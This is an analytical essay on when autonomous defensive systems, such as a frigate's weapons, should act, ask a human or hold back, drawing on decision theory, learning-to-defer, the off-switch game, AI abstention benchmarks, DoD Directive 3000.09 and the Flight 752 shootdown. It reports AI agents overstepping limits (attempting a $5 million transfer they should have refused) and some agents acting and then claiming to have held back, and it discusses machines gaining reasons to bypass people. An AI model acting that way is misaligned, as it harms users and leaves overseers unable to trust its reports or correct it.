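*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) addresses how to combine the evidence. Many systems add up weighted risk signals and refuse to act only if the total reaches a threshold. One software vendor's published example uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. Suppose the frigate applied those numbers to three warnings about a shot: the target is in a civil air route (0.45), its identity is unconfirmed (0.30), and a ferry is underneath (0.25). An unconfirmed target above a ferry would score 0.55, below the threshold, so the frigate would fire.

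Zabolotnii proposes mandatory gates, conditions that must each be met before the system can act. A condition counts as failed if its status is unknown, and high confidence in the others can't make up for a failure. If a required reviewer is missing or late, the system defers or stops. An approval also lapses if the evidence behind it changes, so permission to fire at an aircraft heading for the ship would end if the aircraft turned away.

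The tests used AI coding agents, not weapons. Of 63 constructed cases that the system should have blocked, the vendor's scoring rule let 56 through, while the gates let none through. However, a scoring rule with better settings matched the gates exactly. If every signal is either 0 or 1, the two methods agree whenever the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single warning is then enough to refuse. With the frigate's numbers, that means a threshold of 0.25 or less. The advantage of gates is that adjusting a weight cannot stop a single warning from causing a refusal.

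The gates did worse in a second set of tests. Another company's AI model wrote 79 new faulty cases without seeing the gates, and the gates let through 35. The well-tuned score let through the same 35. Some were outside what the detectors were meant to catch, but no rule for combining warnings can help when there is no warning. If the frigate's gate for civil aircraft relies on flight plans, it will miss a private pilot who didn't file one.

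### When harmless steps add up

One objection to dividing actions into tiers, which Oktenli also raises, is that a series of permitted steps can lead to a result that nobody would have permitted. Suppose an escort boat may move to get a better view, and its gun may intercept drones that threaten it. The software moves the boat 3 kilometres towards an unidentified drone, which is then close enough to count as a threat, so the gun destroys it. The rules allowed both actions, even though the captain never chose to start a fight.

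Oktenli proposes tying authority to the importance of the target. That would help if the last step were a strike on something important, but here it is an ordinary interception. A better remedy is to limit the combined effect of the steps as well as each step. The boat might need approval to close more than 1 kilometre in total on any unidentified contact, and its gun might lose the authority to fire automatically on anything the boat had approached. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, suggest mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, which could work the same way.

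Such limits require the system to keep a record of what has already happened. Zabolotnii tested this with 18 short scenarios. Gates that used only the present situation gave the intended result in 12, while a version with a record did so in all 18. Zabolotnii chose scenarios that need a record, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. Somebody also has to foresee which totals matter. Four boats could each comply with the 1-kilometre limit and still surround a fishing vessel together, unless another limit applies to the group.

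### When defence looks like attack

The other objection is that an opponent may mistake the defensive actions in these tiers for an attack. An evasive turn may point the frigate's bow at another ship, and escort boats spreading out to protect the frigate may appear to be forming up for an attack. Jamming can protect a ship from a missile or blind an opponent just before a strike. If the other side has also delegated its responses, its software may react before either captain understands what happened. Scharre, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, calls the worst version a "flash war", by analogy with sudden stock market crashes driven by automated trading. The analogy may understate the danger, because missile hits can't be undone, whereas an exchange can suspend trading and cancel some trades.

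Part of the answer is to prefer manoeuvres that are hard to misread. Turning away and slowing down are usually less threatening than turning towards the other vessel, and obeying the ordinary collision rules makes a ship easier to predict. But an opponent who learns that the frigate always gives way can push it out of a strait without firing a shot, so the captain needs the option to hold course.

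The table's reversibility ratings also covered only the frigate's own actions. The frigate can undo a turn within a minute, but not the other captain's response to it. The row for evasive turns should therefore be split when another navy is nearby. The computer could still turn away by itself, but a turn towards the other ship would need the officer's approval unless it was the only way to avoid a collision. Pointing a fire-control radar at the other ship would need the captain's approval, because its crew may take that as the last step before a shot.

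## When should the system act, ask or hold back?

The frigate's authority tiers set who may decide on each kind of action. Within a tier, the computer must still determine whether the evidence about a particular contact is good enough to act on. That depends on how likely the computer is to be wrong and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### Chow's rule and the price of a mistake

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should refuse to classify. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a refusal. If the classifier's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p is above 1 − c and refuse otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example, which means the classifier should answer only when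 it is more than 80% sure. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version in which c varies from case to case. That suits a ship, where a refusal means interrupting an officer, which does more harm during an attack than on a quiet watch.

This simple version treats all mistakes as equally bad, but shooting down an airliner and letting a missile through are different disasters. Let F be the cost of a wrong engagement, M the cost of a missed threat and p the probability that the aircraft is a threat. Firing costs (1 − p)F on average and holding costs pM, so firing is better only if

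p > F/(F + M)

If F is 100 and M is 20, the threshold is 100/120, or about 83%. Suppose the computer estimates the probability at 70%, and an officer who answers in time is right in 95% of cases. Each request adds a loss of 1, and the ship holds fire if no answer comes.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Hold | 0.7 × 20 | 14 |
| Ask, if 90% of answers come in time | 1 + 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 14 | 4.4 |
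| Ask, if 20% of answers come in time | 1 + 0.2 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 14 | 12.6 |

The 2.2 is the expected loss from the officer's own mistakes. A wrong answer carries a loss of 20 if the aircraft is a threat and 100 if it isn't, which averages 44 at these odds, and the officer is wrong 5% of the time.

Asking is easily the best choice when the officer usually answers. When only a fifth of the answers arrive in time, asking is barely better than holding, because the ship still holds in most cases.

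Repeating the calculation at other probabilities gives a range in which asking has the lowest expected loss. If 90% of answers arrive in time, the range runs from about 25% to 96%. If only 20% do, it shrinks to between 42% and 85%. So if the officer is overloaded and the computer estimates the probability at 90%, firing without asking has the lowest expected loss. A captain may reasonably find that alarming, since the machine would gain authority to shoot just because its supervisor was busy.

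The officer's accuracy matters as much as speed. The 95% accuracy figure may come from a record of all contacts, most of them easy, whereas the computer asks mainly about hard ones. If the officer is right on only 70% of those, the expected loss from asking is 14.3, slightly more than from holding, even when 90% of answers come in time.

### What the costs leave out

Somebody has to choose F and M, and the threshold depends only on their ratio. The example treats one wrong engagement as equal to five missed threats. A captain who thought a missed missile was as bad as a downed airliner would set both at 100, and the threshold would drop to 50%. The formula leaves out the possibility that the shot starts a war. It also adds up harm to different people as if one party bore it all, even though only the crew, not the passengers, agreed to accept some danger.

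It also treats holding as final. A frigate that holds when the aircraft is 40 kilometres away can still fire at 20 kilometres, perhaps with better evidence, so the expected loss from holding early is usually less than pM. ACAS X allows for waiting, but it relies on a model of how aircraft move, and nobody has a model of an unidentified pilot's intentions.

The biggest weakness of Chow's rule is probably its reliance on an accurate p. The rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has these in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off. Suppose the computer reports 90%, but only 70% of the aircraft it rates that way are threats. The ship fires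 under the rule, with an expected loss of 30, when the expected loss from holding would have been 14.

For these reasons a captain may bar the machine from firing at a possibly crewed aircraft, however likely it is to be a threat, as the last row of the frigate's table does. This is like making F infinite in the formula, which raises the threshold to 100%. If the probability really is 99%, the bar forces the worse choice, because the expected loss is 19.8 from holding fire and 1 from firing. But holding fire is still better if fewer than 83% of the aircraft that the computer rates at 99% turn out to be threats, and warships meet too few such aircraft for anyone to check.

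A requirement for acting can also be unrelated to accuracy. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term "authority gap" for a step that would create a serious commitment that nobody has explicitly approved. Policy, not the software, determines which steps count as serious. Even excellent evidence about the aircraft can't replace the captain's approval. The ICRC's view that people must judge whether an attack is lawful leads to the same conclusion.

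### Learning from past cases when to abstain

Since nobody knows the exact probabilities, designers use past cases to estimate when they can trust a system. In selective prediction, the system decides a case only if its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective risk is the error rate among them. For example, a ship's classifier might make 60 errors if it labelled all 1,000 contacts in a test, but only 8 if it labelled just the 800 it was most confident about. Coverage would fall from 100% to 80%, and selective risk from 6% to 1%.

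With enough labelled cases, a designer can pick a threshold and guarantee, with a stated level of confidence, that the average risk on new cases of the same sort will stay below a target. But the risk for one type of contact can be much higher than the average. If 780 of the 800 contacts were missiles and drones, with 2 errors among them, and the other 20 were light aircraft, with 6 errors, the overall risk would be 1% but the risk for light aircraft would be 30%.

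Selective prediction does not account for the accuracy of the person who receives the remaining cases, but learning to defer does. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes this method, which trains a classifier together with a rejector that predicts when to pass a case to a human expert. The rejector should defer if the officer's expected error plus the penalty for asking is lower than the machine's expected error. For example, a machine that is 80% accurate on some type of contact should keep those cases if officers get only 70% of them right, but a machine that is 95% accurate may still defer if officers are right 99% of the time.

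As training data increase, some training methods provably approach the best division of work between a particular machine and particular people. The data must include those people's own decisions, however, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a new officer or to the same officer under fire.

A rejector may also send people more cases than they can answer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) caps the number of cases each expert receives in a given period, and notes that work balanced over a month may still be unbalanced from day to day. For a ship under attack, the period might have to be a minute. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for changes in human performance as the workload builds up. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) covers how to learn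 what each agent is good at while tasks are still arriving.

A cap on requests has much the same effect as a higher penalty for each one. In the frigate example, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 narrows the range of threat probabilities in which the system asks from 25–96% to 44–92%, so the officer's attention goes where it helps most. At the original penalty, asking about a contact with an 80% probability of being a threat reduces the expected loss by about 12, compared with about 1 for a contact at 30% or 95%. The cap limits the officer's workload, but it doesn't make the cases left to the machine any safer.

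Conformal methods give a set of possible labels instead of a single label. The designer takes n past cases with known answers and scores each by how badly the model did, for instance 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label. For a permitted error rate α, the designer ranks the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 cases and an α of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th score. The set for a new contact contains every label that scores no higher than the cut-off. A set with only "missile" in it might permit automatic interception, while a set with both "missile" and "airliner" would send the case to an officer.

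The true label will be in the set at least 95% of the time, however poor the underlying model is, provided the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. But this guarantee covers all contacts together, and the ship acts alone on only some of them. If "missile" and "airliner" are the only possibilities, a set containing both can't be wrong. So if 80 of 100 contacts get both labels, all 5 permitted errors could fall among the other 20, giving an error rate of 25% in the cases where the ship acts alone.

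Calibrating separately on airliners limits how often the system rules out "airliner" when the contact is one. But limiting that error to 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 recorded airliners, and they would have to resemble a silent airliner flying straight at a warship.

### When the next case is unlike the last

These guarantees all depend on new cases resembling the old ones. They may fail without any on-screen warning when a ship moves to another region or meets a new type of missile. Low confidence does not reliably reveal unfamiliar cases either. A classifier with only two labels, missile and airliner, has to divide its probability between them, so it may report a weather balloon as 95% likely to be a missile.

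Deliberate deception is worse than accidental error because the opponent chooses what to show the system. An error rate of 1% in tests means that the system gets one contact in a hundred wrong when nobody is trying to deceive it. If an enemy learns what those contacts look like and sends only those, the error rate rises to 100%. An enemy could also make harmless contacts look ambiguous, so that officers spend their time answering the system's questions about them.

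Some conformal methods adjust the cut-off in response to observed errors, which can keep the long-run error rate steady while conditions drift. They suit a system that gets prompt feedback on its decisions and can tolerate a few mistakes while it adjusts. For a ship that fires on aircraft, where even a few mistakes are unacceptable, the captain's limits on where, when and at what it may fire are a better safeguard because they hold whether or not the classifier is reliable.

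### Why a machine might gain by deferring

In all of these methods, designers impose abstention from outside. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, have also asked whether a machine could have an incentive to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot built to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what the person values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

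Let U be the action's value to the person, with switching off worth 0. Acting at once is worth the average of U. If the person always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, waiting for their decision is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting or switching off, and it is worth more than both if, as far as the robot knows, U could be either positive or negative.

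The frigate's numbers fit this model. Compared with holding, firing gains 20 with probability 70% and loses 100 with probability 30%, so firing at once is worth 14 − 30 = −16 on average. Waiting for a captain who is never wrong is worth 14. If the captain is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth 14 − 44e, which is better than holding only if e is below about 32%.

The robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone therefore depends on the person being reasonably reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes surer of what the person wants. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision, and expects to do worse by waiting if the person might make a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch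 Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not perfectly rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

Misplaced certainty is dangerous because it removes a machine's incentive to accept correction when the machine most needs it.

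The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. The frigate's captain knows what the crew values but not who is in the aircraft, and the computer may have sensor data that the captain hasn't seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows for such private information. It finds that private information can give a machine new reasons to bypass the person, and that simple remedies, such as telling the person more, may make the problem worse.

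A warship doesn't have to rely on incentives, because a keyed switch can keep the launchers disabled whatever the software calculates. The game matters more for AI systems with enough capability and access to get around such a switch.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Much learning software improves by trial and error, which is of little use if a single error is catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a machine that can ask a mentor what to do. They score the machine by multiplying together its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe in each round. This standard is demanding, because a machine that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe.

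The starting point is a proof that, in the worst case, a machine whose rate of asking its mentor for help falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into so many independent regions that the machine never asks about most of them and can only guess what to do there.

Two assumptions rescue the machine. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough to learn, in a precise mathematical sense. And what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones:

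|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. The algorithm mostly follows its current estimate of the mentor's policy and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor is known to have taken the proposed action. As the number of rounds grows, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero. One version of the proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it covers a narrower class of mentor behaviour.

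The rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on that rate falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of rounds. With 10 numbers, halving the bound takes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, times as many rounds. Real systems may do far better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that a ship's computer will soon be safe on its own.

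The assumption about similar situations is also doubtful in air defence, where a missile and an airliner can produce nearly identical radar tracks but require opposite actions. The mentor must also be almost always safe and must answer before the round ends. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

Later work extends this idea. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study settings where each action can change the situations that follow, sometimes irreversibly. Their agent still performs well while asking for help less and less often. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a mentor's policy whenever its estimate of future value falls too low. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller to choose between asking the user,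 searching for information, taking a reversible action and committing to an irreversible one. The option to search is useful because a second sensor may settle the question in the frigate example more easily than an officer can.

### Do current AI models know when to abstain?

Missile defences such as Phalanx work without language models, but commanders may use them to interpret reports and propose plans. A language model that guesses when it should abstain could mislead commanders before any weapon is active.

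In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question requires calculating a dog's medicine at 5 milligrams per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. Larger models were barely better at abstaining than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable without reporting this in their answers.

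Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of the problem to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always raises the expected score. They propose stating a confidence target and penalising wrong answers to match. If a wrong answer loses five points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 83% sure. The frigate has the same threshold, because F is five times M.

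*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions, found that models with higher general intelligence did not reliably have lower rates of false answers. Newer models have improved. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the Google model's gains to fewer hallucinations, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks the successor first on AA-Omniscience.

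Models also use their own confidence, to some extent, to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, without being given a threshold. When it was given one, it followed it only partly. A default of 39% might be fine for a quiz, but the harm from a wrong decision on the frigate requires a threshold more than twice as high.

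A system that abstains more often doesn't necessarily judge better when to abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain, then asked them again with the correct answer replaced by a wrong one. With the correct answer available, abstention ranged from 0% for one ChatGPT model to 63% for another, ChatGPT Astra. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. Most of the models could barely tell when every option was wrong, although the test is somewhat harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain both times.

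AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, are a closer comparison with a defensive system because they can take irreversible actions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while choosing at random whether to act would achieve at most 25%. On average, the models completed 81% of the safe tasks and abstained from 59% of the others.

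Some of the individual failures are more worrying than the average results. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have refused, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In 2.6% of the cases that called for abstention, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. The models were no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only asked for a report. Stronger models have come out since, but progress across generations was uneven. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than earlier ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining.

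Agents are also poor at asking for missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several essential details in each of 300 software engineering and database tasks and let the agent question a simulated colleague. With complete information, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to work out what to ask, the best model solved under 40% of the database tasks, and the best on software engineering solved about a tenth. Some models rarely asked and guessed instead, while others asked many vague questions.

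Training can change this. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, and it improved even on the type of task it had not trained on. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on a single example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. This is encouraging for designers, but it also suggests that a minor update could unintentionally change when a model abstains.

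The alternative is to put the check outside the model, as Oktenli proposes for weapons. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested an external check that blocks an agent's next step if an input, confirmation or approval is missing. Across 144 scenarios and seven model families, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorised tasks usable. That trade-off may be worthwhile for office software, but a ship's gun could not enter service if its check let through roughly one hazardous action in ten.

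## What should happen when nobody answers or contact is lost?

A system that asks a person for a decision needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. In the cost example, the frigate holds fire if nobody answers. Holding fire is reasonable when the target is an unidentified aircraft, but no single rule suits every vehicle and action.

A ground robot that loses its radio link can usually stop where it is, though stopping on a narrow bridge may block an ambulance. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. A missile defence that holds fire may let a missile through to the people it was protecting.

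Nuclear weapons pose an especially hard version of this problem because they should always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, since measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. A lock that needs a code from headquarters makes unauthorised use much harder. But if an attack destroys headquarters before anyone sends the code, the weapon won't work when it should. Giving the crew the code in advance solves that problem but weakens the protection against unauthorised use.

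Missile defence has the same dilemma with less time to resolve it. A 10-second delay may not matter for a bomber that is hours from its target, but can make an interceptor useless. Designers can't resolve the dilemma by giving up "always", because American policy, in Directive 3000.09, rules out constant abstention.

### A ladder for movement, and a separate rule for force

Designers can arrange a vehicle's fallback states as a ladder. The vehicle moves to another rung when its present one stops being safe.

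| Fallback | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on a pre-approved route | The link often drops out briefly | The route may no longer be clear |
| Loiter | The link will probably return soon | The vehicle uses up fuel and may block others |
| Return | The vehicle has enough fuel and a safe way home | Its own side may mistake it for an attacker |
| Land or stop | It can't get home or can't navigate | It may hit someone, block a road or fall into enemy hands |
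| Disarm | Its permission to use force has run out | Whatever it was protecting loses a defender |

Not every vehicle can use every fallback step. A ground robot may go straight to stopping, while a satellite can only continue on its orbit and keep avoiding collisions.

Fuel limits how long an aircraft can loiter. If E is its remaining flying time, d the distance home, v its speed over the ground and r the reserve, the longest it can wait is

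t = E − d/v − r

A drone 90 kilometres from base with 60 minutes of fuel, including a 10-minute reserve, can loiter for about 17 minutes if it flies home at 45 metres a second. If a headwind slows it to 35 metres a second on the way back, it can loiter for only about 7 minutes. A fixed 15-minute timer would be safe in calm air but would use up about 8 of the 10 reserve minutes in the headwind, so the drone should keep recalculating how long it can loiter.

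Returning to base is harder for a group of drones. If the base's transmitter fails, every drone loses contact at once and they may all head home together. Planners therefore need to give them different heights and arrival times beforehand, and tell friendly air defences which route they will use.

Disarming is at the bottom of the ladder, but an armed vehicle may need to do it first. Whether to disarm should be decided separately from how to move, because the safest way to move has little to do with whether a gun should stay active. Suppose one of the frigate's escort boats carries a gun and loses its link. The boat can keep steering and obeying the collision rules for hours. Its permission to fire can lapse after 20 seconds, and the gun then cannot fire until somebody gives a new order. If one default governed both, the designer would have to choose between a boat that stops in the middle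 of a shipping lane and one that sails on with an active, unsupervised gun.

### What silence counts as

Silence counts as a refusal under management by consent ("stop unless approved") and as approval under management by exception ("proceed unless refused"). When the officer answers every request in time, both rules produce the same actions.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 requests, 100 get no answer, and the officer would refuse 1 in 20. If the unanswered requests are typical, the officer would have approved 95 of them and refused 5. A "stop unless approved" rule blocks the 95 actions the officer wanted, while a "proceed unless refused" rule carries out the 5 the officer would have stopped. For evasive turns in open water, 5 needless turns are probably better than 95 missed ones. For shots at aircraft that may have people aboard, the 5 shots the officer would have stopped could hit airliners.

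However, officers probably take longest over doubtful cases, so the requests that time out may include a larger share that an officer would have refused. If so, the overall refusal rate understates the danger of "proceed unless refused".

Each request also needs a deadline early enough for the default to work. In the earlier missile example, the officer had at most 12 seconds to answer before it was too late for a launch to be useful. If the system waits the full 12 seconds for one officer, nobody else has time to answer. It could pass the request to a deputy after 6 seconds or ask both officers at once, but then the ship needs a rule for when they disagree.

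Silence may mean that the officer is still thinking or is dead, or that the request never arrived. An automatic receipt from the officer's console shows whether the request arrived. If no receipt comes back, the system can try another link immediately instead of waiting for an answer.

### Permissions that expire

A permission that expires on its own is a better safeguard against lost contact than one that must be cancelled, because the cancellation message may not get through.

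Suppose the frigate renews the escort boat's permission to fire every 5 seconds, and each renewal lasts 20 seconds. The boat can miss three renewals in a row and keep its permission. If the link fails completely, the gun stays active for at most 20 seconds, long enough for a boat travelling at 30 knots to cover about 300 metres. A 6-second permission would cut that distance to about 90 metres, but one lost message would disarm the gun until an officer restored permission.

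No officer can press a button every 5 seconds all day, so the ship's computer would have to send these renewals. They show that the radio works, but not that anyone is paying attention. The captain's 10-minute limit on the gun's automatic mode addresses this, because a person has to renew it. The boat should need both permissions to fire.

The approval period should also start when the officer approves the action, not when the boat receives the approval. Otherwise, a radio message delayed by 40 seconds could authorise a shot at an aircraft that has since turned away. If approvals last 15 seconds, this one should expire before it arrives. This requires the officer's and boat's clocks to agree, so a boat that can't check its clock should treat the approval as expired.

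### The lost-contact clause

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 used to have an explicit rule for lost contact. The 2012 edition required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle had poor communications or lost them, it would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected.

The clause did not require the weapon to stop, so a drone sent to attack a particular ship could finish the attack after losing its link, even if the commander had since learned that the ship was surrendering and the commander wanted to call the drone back.

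The 2023 edition omits the clause, though this may matter less than it seems. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, so one that chose its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) notes that the new text makes clear such a weapon needs review. The 2012 clause wasn't an absolute ban either, because senior officials could approve exceptions. The practical difference is that designers no longer have an explicit statement of what a drone must not do when it loses contact.

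Defensive weapons that are exempt from senior review raise a more serious problem, because some may have nobody nearby to shut them down if their link fails. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, explains that it exempted supervised weapons only if they were in the same place as people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The 2023 edition also exempts weapons located elsewhere that defend a base over a network, and supervised weapons on uncrewed vessels.

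The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can end an engagement even when the weapon fails, and its definition of failure includes degraded communications. Together, these definitions seem to require that operators can still stop a distant weapon when the link is poor. If the link is lost, the only realistic way to end the engagement is for the weapon to stop by itself. The department's directive doesn't include a sentence saying this, and a clear one would be useful.

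A weapon that can't keep to its commander's limits on time and area must stop or ask for input. Scharre notes that the 2012 edition limited only time and that the limit on area is new. This rule helps to some extent when contact is lost, because the weapon can't ask and so has to stop. But it applies only when the weapon can't stay within its limits. A drone that loses contact one minute into a two-hour mission over a large area could comply with the rule and still attack without supervision for most of the two hours.

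The wording may change again. NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered an update, also calls for an annual review, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 soon after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The unit was already required to hold fire if it lost contact, but the operator fired anyway. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, in *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), states that operators who can't reach the coordination centre and receive no command to fire "are not authorized to fire".

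About four hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected a counter-attack. It placed mobile missile launchers near Tehran's international airport and put them on high alert, but kept the airspace open. According to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a forensic study that drew on classified intelligence, the only precaution applied to this flight was that the military had to clear it for departure, which it did.

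One launcher's direction display was wrong by about 105 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, to the south-east of the launcher, but it appeared to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. These are the main events in local time, as the Canadian study gives them, largely from Iran's final report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator probably mistakes it for a cruise missile |
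| 06:14:19 | The operator reports the target, but the message doesn't reach the coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires without a reply |
| 06:14:56 | The first missile explodes |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The operator waited only 20 seconds between the failed message and the first launch. Missile experts told the Canadian team that even after launch, an operator could probably have made a missile miss by cutting off its radar guidance at any time before it reached the target.

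The Government of Canada found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval, but it couldn't confirm that the operator had tried to call. It found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that either the network or the people at the other end were overloaded. Iran didn't explain what backup links the unit had, if any.

The Canadian team also rejected Iran's placing the blame on the operator alone. Nine other flights had left the airport that night, and a misaligned launcher would probably have shown those in the wrong place too, so the unit's commanders should have noticed the fault. Iran said the error arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54, and the unit then stayed on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off. The Canadian team found this hard to believe on a night of such high alert. Even on Iran's account, four airliners took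 off between the move and flight 752.

Both governments had an interest in the outcome. Iran's investigators left the military's wider conduct out of their inquiry, and many of the dead were Canadian citizens or residents. But the two accounts agree that procedure required approval to fire and that the operator fired without it.

### Why discipline alone is a weak default

Iran's investigators describe a chain of four errors: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the unauthorised launch. They say the aircraft would have been safe if any one of them had not happened. The errors weren't independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, for example, multiplying would give 1 in 100 million. The alert filled the network with traffic, made an attack seem likely and put pressure on a crew who knew that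 attackers usually strike missile launchers first.

The last safeguard was a rule for the operator that nothing in the launcher enforced. Such a rule is weakest when contact fails, because the operator then faces a frightening display with no one to correct it. The problem also exists outside Iran. Just Security describes some weapons that could act autonomously as held back "by doctrine and policy alone".

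If the launcher had needed current electronic permission from the centre, it would not have fired either missile. That is a strong argument for building the default of holding fire into the equipment wherever a target may have people aboard. But if a real cruise missile had come while the network was similarly overloaded, the same requirement would have stopped the crew from defending themselves. An override switch would reduce that danger, but the decision to fire would again depend on the operator's discipline.

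### If an enemy breaks the link

The main objection to holding fire when contact is lost is that an enemy could disable the defence by cutting its communications. The American bombers' turn-back rule had the same weakness, since silencing the transmitters would have sent the bombers home. The objection is serious for a base under missile attack, because a defence that needs contact with headquarters may fail in the kind of attack it was built for.

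Losing contact should never give the machine more authority. If it did, an enemy could break the link to make the defence fire at airliners or at its own side's aircraft. The machine can, however, keep some of the authority it already had.

The captain could grant beforehand a narrow permission for self-defence that survives a loss of contact. For a limited time, the frigate might keep the authority to intercept uncrewed missiles that are about to hit it, while its authority to fire at anything else lapses. An enemy would then gain much less by breaking the link. Such a rule might also have protected flight 752. According to experts whom the Government of Canada consulted, the misalignment should have changed only the aircraft's apparent direction, not its speed or climb. If the launcher had been allowed to fire without contact only at objects flying level or descending towards it, it would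 have had no permission to fire at a climbing airliner. This assumes that it measured height accurately, which is uncertain. The frigate's self-defence permission would not help against a crewed attacker, because it would not cover an aircraft that may have people aboard.

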